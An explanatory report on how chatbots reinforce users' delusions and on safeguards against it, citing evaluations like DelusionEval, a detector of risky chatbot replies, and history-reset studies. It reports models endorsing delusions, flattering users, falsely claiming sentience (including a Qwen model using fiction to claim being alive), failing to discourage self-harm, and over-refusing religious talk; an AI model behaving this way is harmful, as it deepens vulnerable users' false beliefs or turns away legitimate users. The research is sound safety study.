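Companies can also train a chatbot not to claim feelings, and not to tell users that they are chosen or have made a historic discovery. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how often more recent models still do these things. It used 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported delusions and psychological harm. The model under test generated one reply to each user message, given the excerpt up to that point. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour.

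| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Ascribed grand significance | Misrepresented itself as sentient | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 13.9 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 22.3 | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 33.3 | 50.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 49.1 | 66.2 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.1 | 45.4 | 30.0 |
| Replies in the original logs | 85.4 | 81.8 | 81.1 | 28.0 |

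The researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had often shown the behaviour, so these figures are not rates for everyday use. But the models all read the same messages, so the figures do show that training makes a large difference. Newer and larger models were not always safer. GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, scored all the replies and may have favoured those written in a style like its own.

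A strict rule against such claims could also interfere with religious discussion and fiction. The models refused in 5.4% of replies overall, but in 18.4% of replies for excerpts chosen for their metaphysical themes. Some of those refusals may have been right, since every excerpt came from someone who had been harmed. A chatbot that refused as readily with everyone would often turn away people who just wanted to talk about God or the nature of the mind.

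Fiction is difficult to handle because a chatbot can use it to make claims it would otherwise avoid. In one conversation about AI sentience, a Qwen model wrote in its working text that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the story it was alive through the user's love. A company could ban such claims in stories too, but then people could no longer have a chatbot voice a conscious robot in a play they write together.

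### A false claim or a worldview?

A rule about facts would interfere less with religion than a rule about topics. Sharma and colleagues rated separately whether Claude might have distorted a user's picture of reality and whether it had taken over the user's moral judgement. Telling a woman that her neighbours were spying on her, for example, would be a claim about reality, while telling her that they were bad people would mainly be a value judgement. The researchers wanted a chatbot to be accurate about reality and to help users work out their own values.

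Spiritual beliefs don't fit clearly into either category. The study classified Claude's responses as severe reality distortion when Claude told users they were prophets or divine beings, in words such as "CONFIRMED". By that standard, Claude could presumably still explain what a tradition teaches about prophets, or ask what being a prophet means to the person, as long as it didn't confirm that the person was one. Some believers would still take the lack of confirmation as disbelief.

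To measure how often such distortion occurs, the researchers analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. "Severe" meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion or given fabricated information. This happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases daily.

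In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. Some of these users had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most expressed no regret and still held the belief. The true rate is probably higher, because people may act on a belief without telling the chatbot. Anthropic's own model also graded the conversations, although its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

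Most of the distortion came from Claude agreeing too readily or sounding too certain, and it rarely invented facts. So a chatbot that never invented facts could still do much of the harm, as the simulations of truthful but selective chatbots also suggest.

### Detecting risk across a conversation

A single strange message means little, so a company may want to look for patterns within or across conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced such an update in May. A specialised model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use when answering later messages. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports that the notes are temporary and that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them.

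In OpenAI's tests, performance in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, according to NeuronFeed. The company started with these dangers rather than delusions, so the results don't show whether the notes would help someone like Brooks, whose conversation was about mathematics.

False alarms are hard to avoid when the problem is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 560 people and wrongly flag about 10,000, so roughly 19 out of 20 flags would be mistakes. That might be acceptable if a flag only makes the next reply more careful, but it would be much harder to justify if a flag locked an account or alerted a relative.

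Detection also helps only if the chatbot has guidance on how to respond. Aquilina and colleagues tested several safeguards on the four weaker models in their study. Asking a model to assess the user's distress before replying did not reduce its endorsement of delusions. The only safeguard that clearly reduced it was asking the model to judge whether the user was deluded and then write itself advice on how to reply. But the models often misjudged who was deluded. One wrongly flagged delusions in 62% of messages from distressed users who had none, and another missed 80% of the messages that contained delusions.

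*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Microsoft researchers built for eight chatbot behaviours, including claiming to be conscious, asking the user to stay because the chatbot would be lonely, and promising to agree whatever the evidence. The detector examines only what the chatbot writes, to avoid diagnosing users. A statistical model that needs little compute screens every reply, and a language model checks the suspicious ones. In a test on replies that a person had labelled, 86% of the detector's flags were correct and it found 76% of the examples, averaged across the eight behaviours.

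The researchers also ran the detector on ordinary conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The first stage cut the number of language-model checks by 97%, which would make it affordable to monitor a large service. The full detector flagged 1.5% of replies, while the language model alone flagged 0.4%. This is odd, because the detector is supposed to flag only replies that the language model confirms.

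The detector flagged 14.9% of replies in the DelusionEval conversations. After one flagged reply, the next was about four to seven times as likely as usual to show the same behaviour. Akpinar and colleagues see this as a reason to track behaviour over time. But some conversations are about AI consciousness from beginning to end, which would produce clusters of flags even if the chatbot's behaviour wasn't getting worse.

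Role-play was a problem here too. The language model flagged 26.7% of replies from the companion chatbot Replika for claiming a physical body, and most of those replies contained stage directions like those used in role-play. None of the eight behaviours covers endorsing a false belief or calling an idea historic, so the detector could miss a conversation like Brooks's almost entirely. The researchers also had no data on what happened to users, and they warn against treating a flag as evidence of harm.

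### Limiting or resetting the history

A chatbot's safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in its own chatbot in 2025, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). The company later reported more than 95% reliability in difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm. But in the DelusionEval tests, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies to users who expressed suicidal thoughts, and the rate rose to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation.

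A company could tell the model to disregard earlier claims or remove them. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) compared these approaches using multiple-choice questions such as "Are toads frogs?" A simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer and then withdrew it. Shnaidman tested seven small models on two sets of questions and checked whether each model's answers returned to what they would have been without the pressure.

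| What happened after the pressure | Combinations that recovered |
|---|---|
| The user retracted the claim, the system warned the model about it, or the model checked its own answer | 2–3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaced the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| A reconstruction of the factual task replaced it | 12 of 14 |
| The conversation was gone | 14 of 14 |

Removing some of the user's insistent messages helped, but the models recovered fully only when all of them were gone. When Shnaidman kept the conversation but added trustworthy information about the question, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. However, nobody could supply such information about a newly invented theory like chronoarithmics. Larger models may recover more easily than the small ones in this study.

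Deleting the history also makes a chatbot less safe in one way, because it removes the warning signs. In the test with the fictional user Lee, for example, the safer models did better after reading part of his delusional conversation. Users would also lose useful context, such as the details of a long project or an illness, and some people who regard a chatbot as a companion would feel the reset as a loss.

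A summary of the conversation might keep the warning signs and leave out the flattery, but would need careful wording. Shnaidman's neutral summary stated that nothing the user had claimed counted as verified evidence. Aquilina and colleagues also had models summarise the conversation before replying, but this made the models less likely to direct users to help. They suspect that summarising led the models to rehearse the delusion.

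Saved memories raise the same problem across conversations. OpenAI's review of the GPT-4o episode reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so in general. DelusionEval did not include memory systems, so its results may not apply to products that use them.

### Prompting breaks

In 2025, OpenAI added gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions, but its October report includes no figure for their effect. Reminders are easy to add and might protect sleep, which several people in the reported cases had lost. They are also easy to dismiss, particularly for someone who believes that the world's banks depend on them continuing the conversation. Users who do take a break can return to the same conversation afterward unless the company also changes the chat history.

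A fixed limit on conversation length is harder to ignore than a reminder. The breakup chatbot that Menzel and colleagues tested stopped after at most 18 turns and still seemed to help, so a short session can be enough for a chatbot with one narrow purpose. But the same limit would make a general chatbot almost useless for a long programming task, and it could cut off someone in distress who had nobody else to talk to. A company could test milder options by randomly assigning users to different reminders and measuring how long they keep chatting and how late they stay up.

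### Referral to other people

When a chatbot suggests calling a friend, a doctor or a crisis line, it may put the user in touch with someone who can notice things that a chatbot can't. Aquilina and colleagues found that weaker models can be less likely to suggest this when the user has delusions. When simulated users talked about harming themselves or others, one small model directed them to help in 37.2% of replies if they had no delusion, but in only 8.3% if they did. It recognised the distress about equally well in both cases when asked to assess it. The better models suggested help more often to users with delusions.

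In addition to crisis lines, OpenAI has introduced parental controls. It also announced in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that adults would be able to choose a trusted contact. Choosing someone in advance gives users more say than an unexpected call to their family would. It won't help people who have nobody to choose, and someone who already believes their relatives are plotting against them may remove the contact.

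Referral can also be insulting or useless. A person describing an ordinary religious experience may resent advice to see a psychiatrist and be slower to mention a real problem later. Most studies count only whether the chatbot suggested help, not whether anyone followed the suggestion.

### Testing the app that people use

Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets a program send messages straight to the model. The consumer app can add its own instructions, filters and memory. To check whether the app gives different results, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each in October 2025. Another language model played the user, starting from 14 openings about conspiracies, signs of mania or psychosis, and home-made scientific theories. They tested each opening on GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the API and the ChatGPT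 app. For the app, research assistants copied the messages across by hand. Two research assistants graded every reply for behaviours such as flattery, reinforcing delusions and suggesting help.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, where it suggested help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, so researchers can't simply adjust API results up or down to predict what users will see. The same caution applies to the DelusionEval scores.

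In the app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. The two models suggested getting help about equally often overall. GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, when a user in a spiral would be likely to need it. GPT-5 still flattered the user almost once per reply. In one conversation, the simulated user said they had called a crisis line, then that they were in an ambulance, then that they had reached hospital. GPT-5 responded encouragingly throughout, although a person in that situation would be unlikely to keep typing.

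The audit was small, its graders agreed only moderately, and the models are now old. Its most lasting result may be that test scores go out of date quickly. In an earlier test of GPT-5 through the API in August 2025, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed, although the model had the same name. OpenAI measured its own improvements against the 15 August version of GPT-5, so the reversal may be independent evidence that its safety training worked. It also means that the company could undo the improvement without changing the model's name.

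Moore and colleagues note in the DelusionEval paper that lawsuits have alleged that GPT-4o intensified delusions and suicidal thinking. Aquilina and colleagues, who used court documents among the sources for their invented users, label the allegations in one complaint against OpenAI as not adjudicated. Moore and colleagues also note that 42 US attorneys general have demanded that AI companies guard against sycophancy and "delusional outputs". The attorneys general sent their letter in December 2025. To check whether a company had complied, a regulator would need to test the consumer app in long conversations with memory turned on, and repeat the tests after every update.
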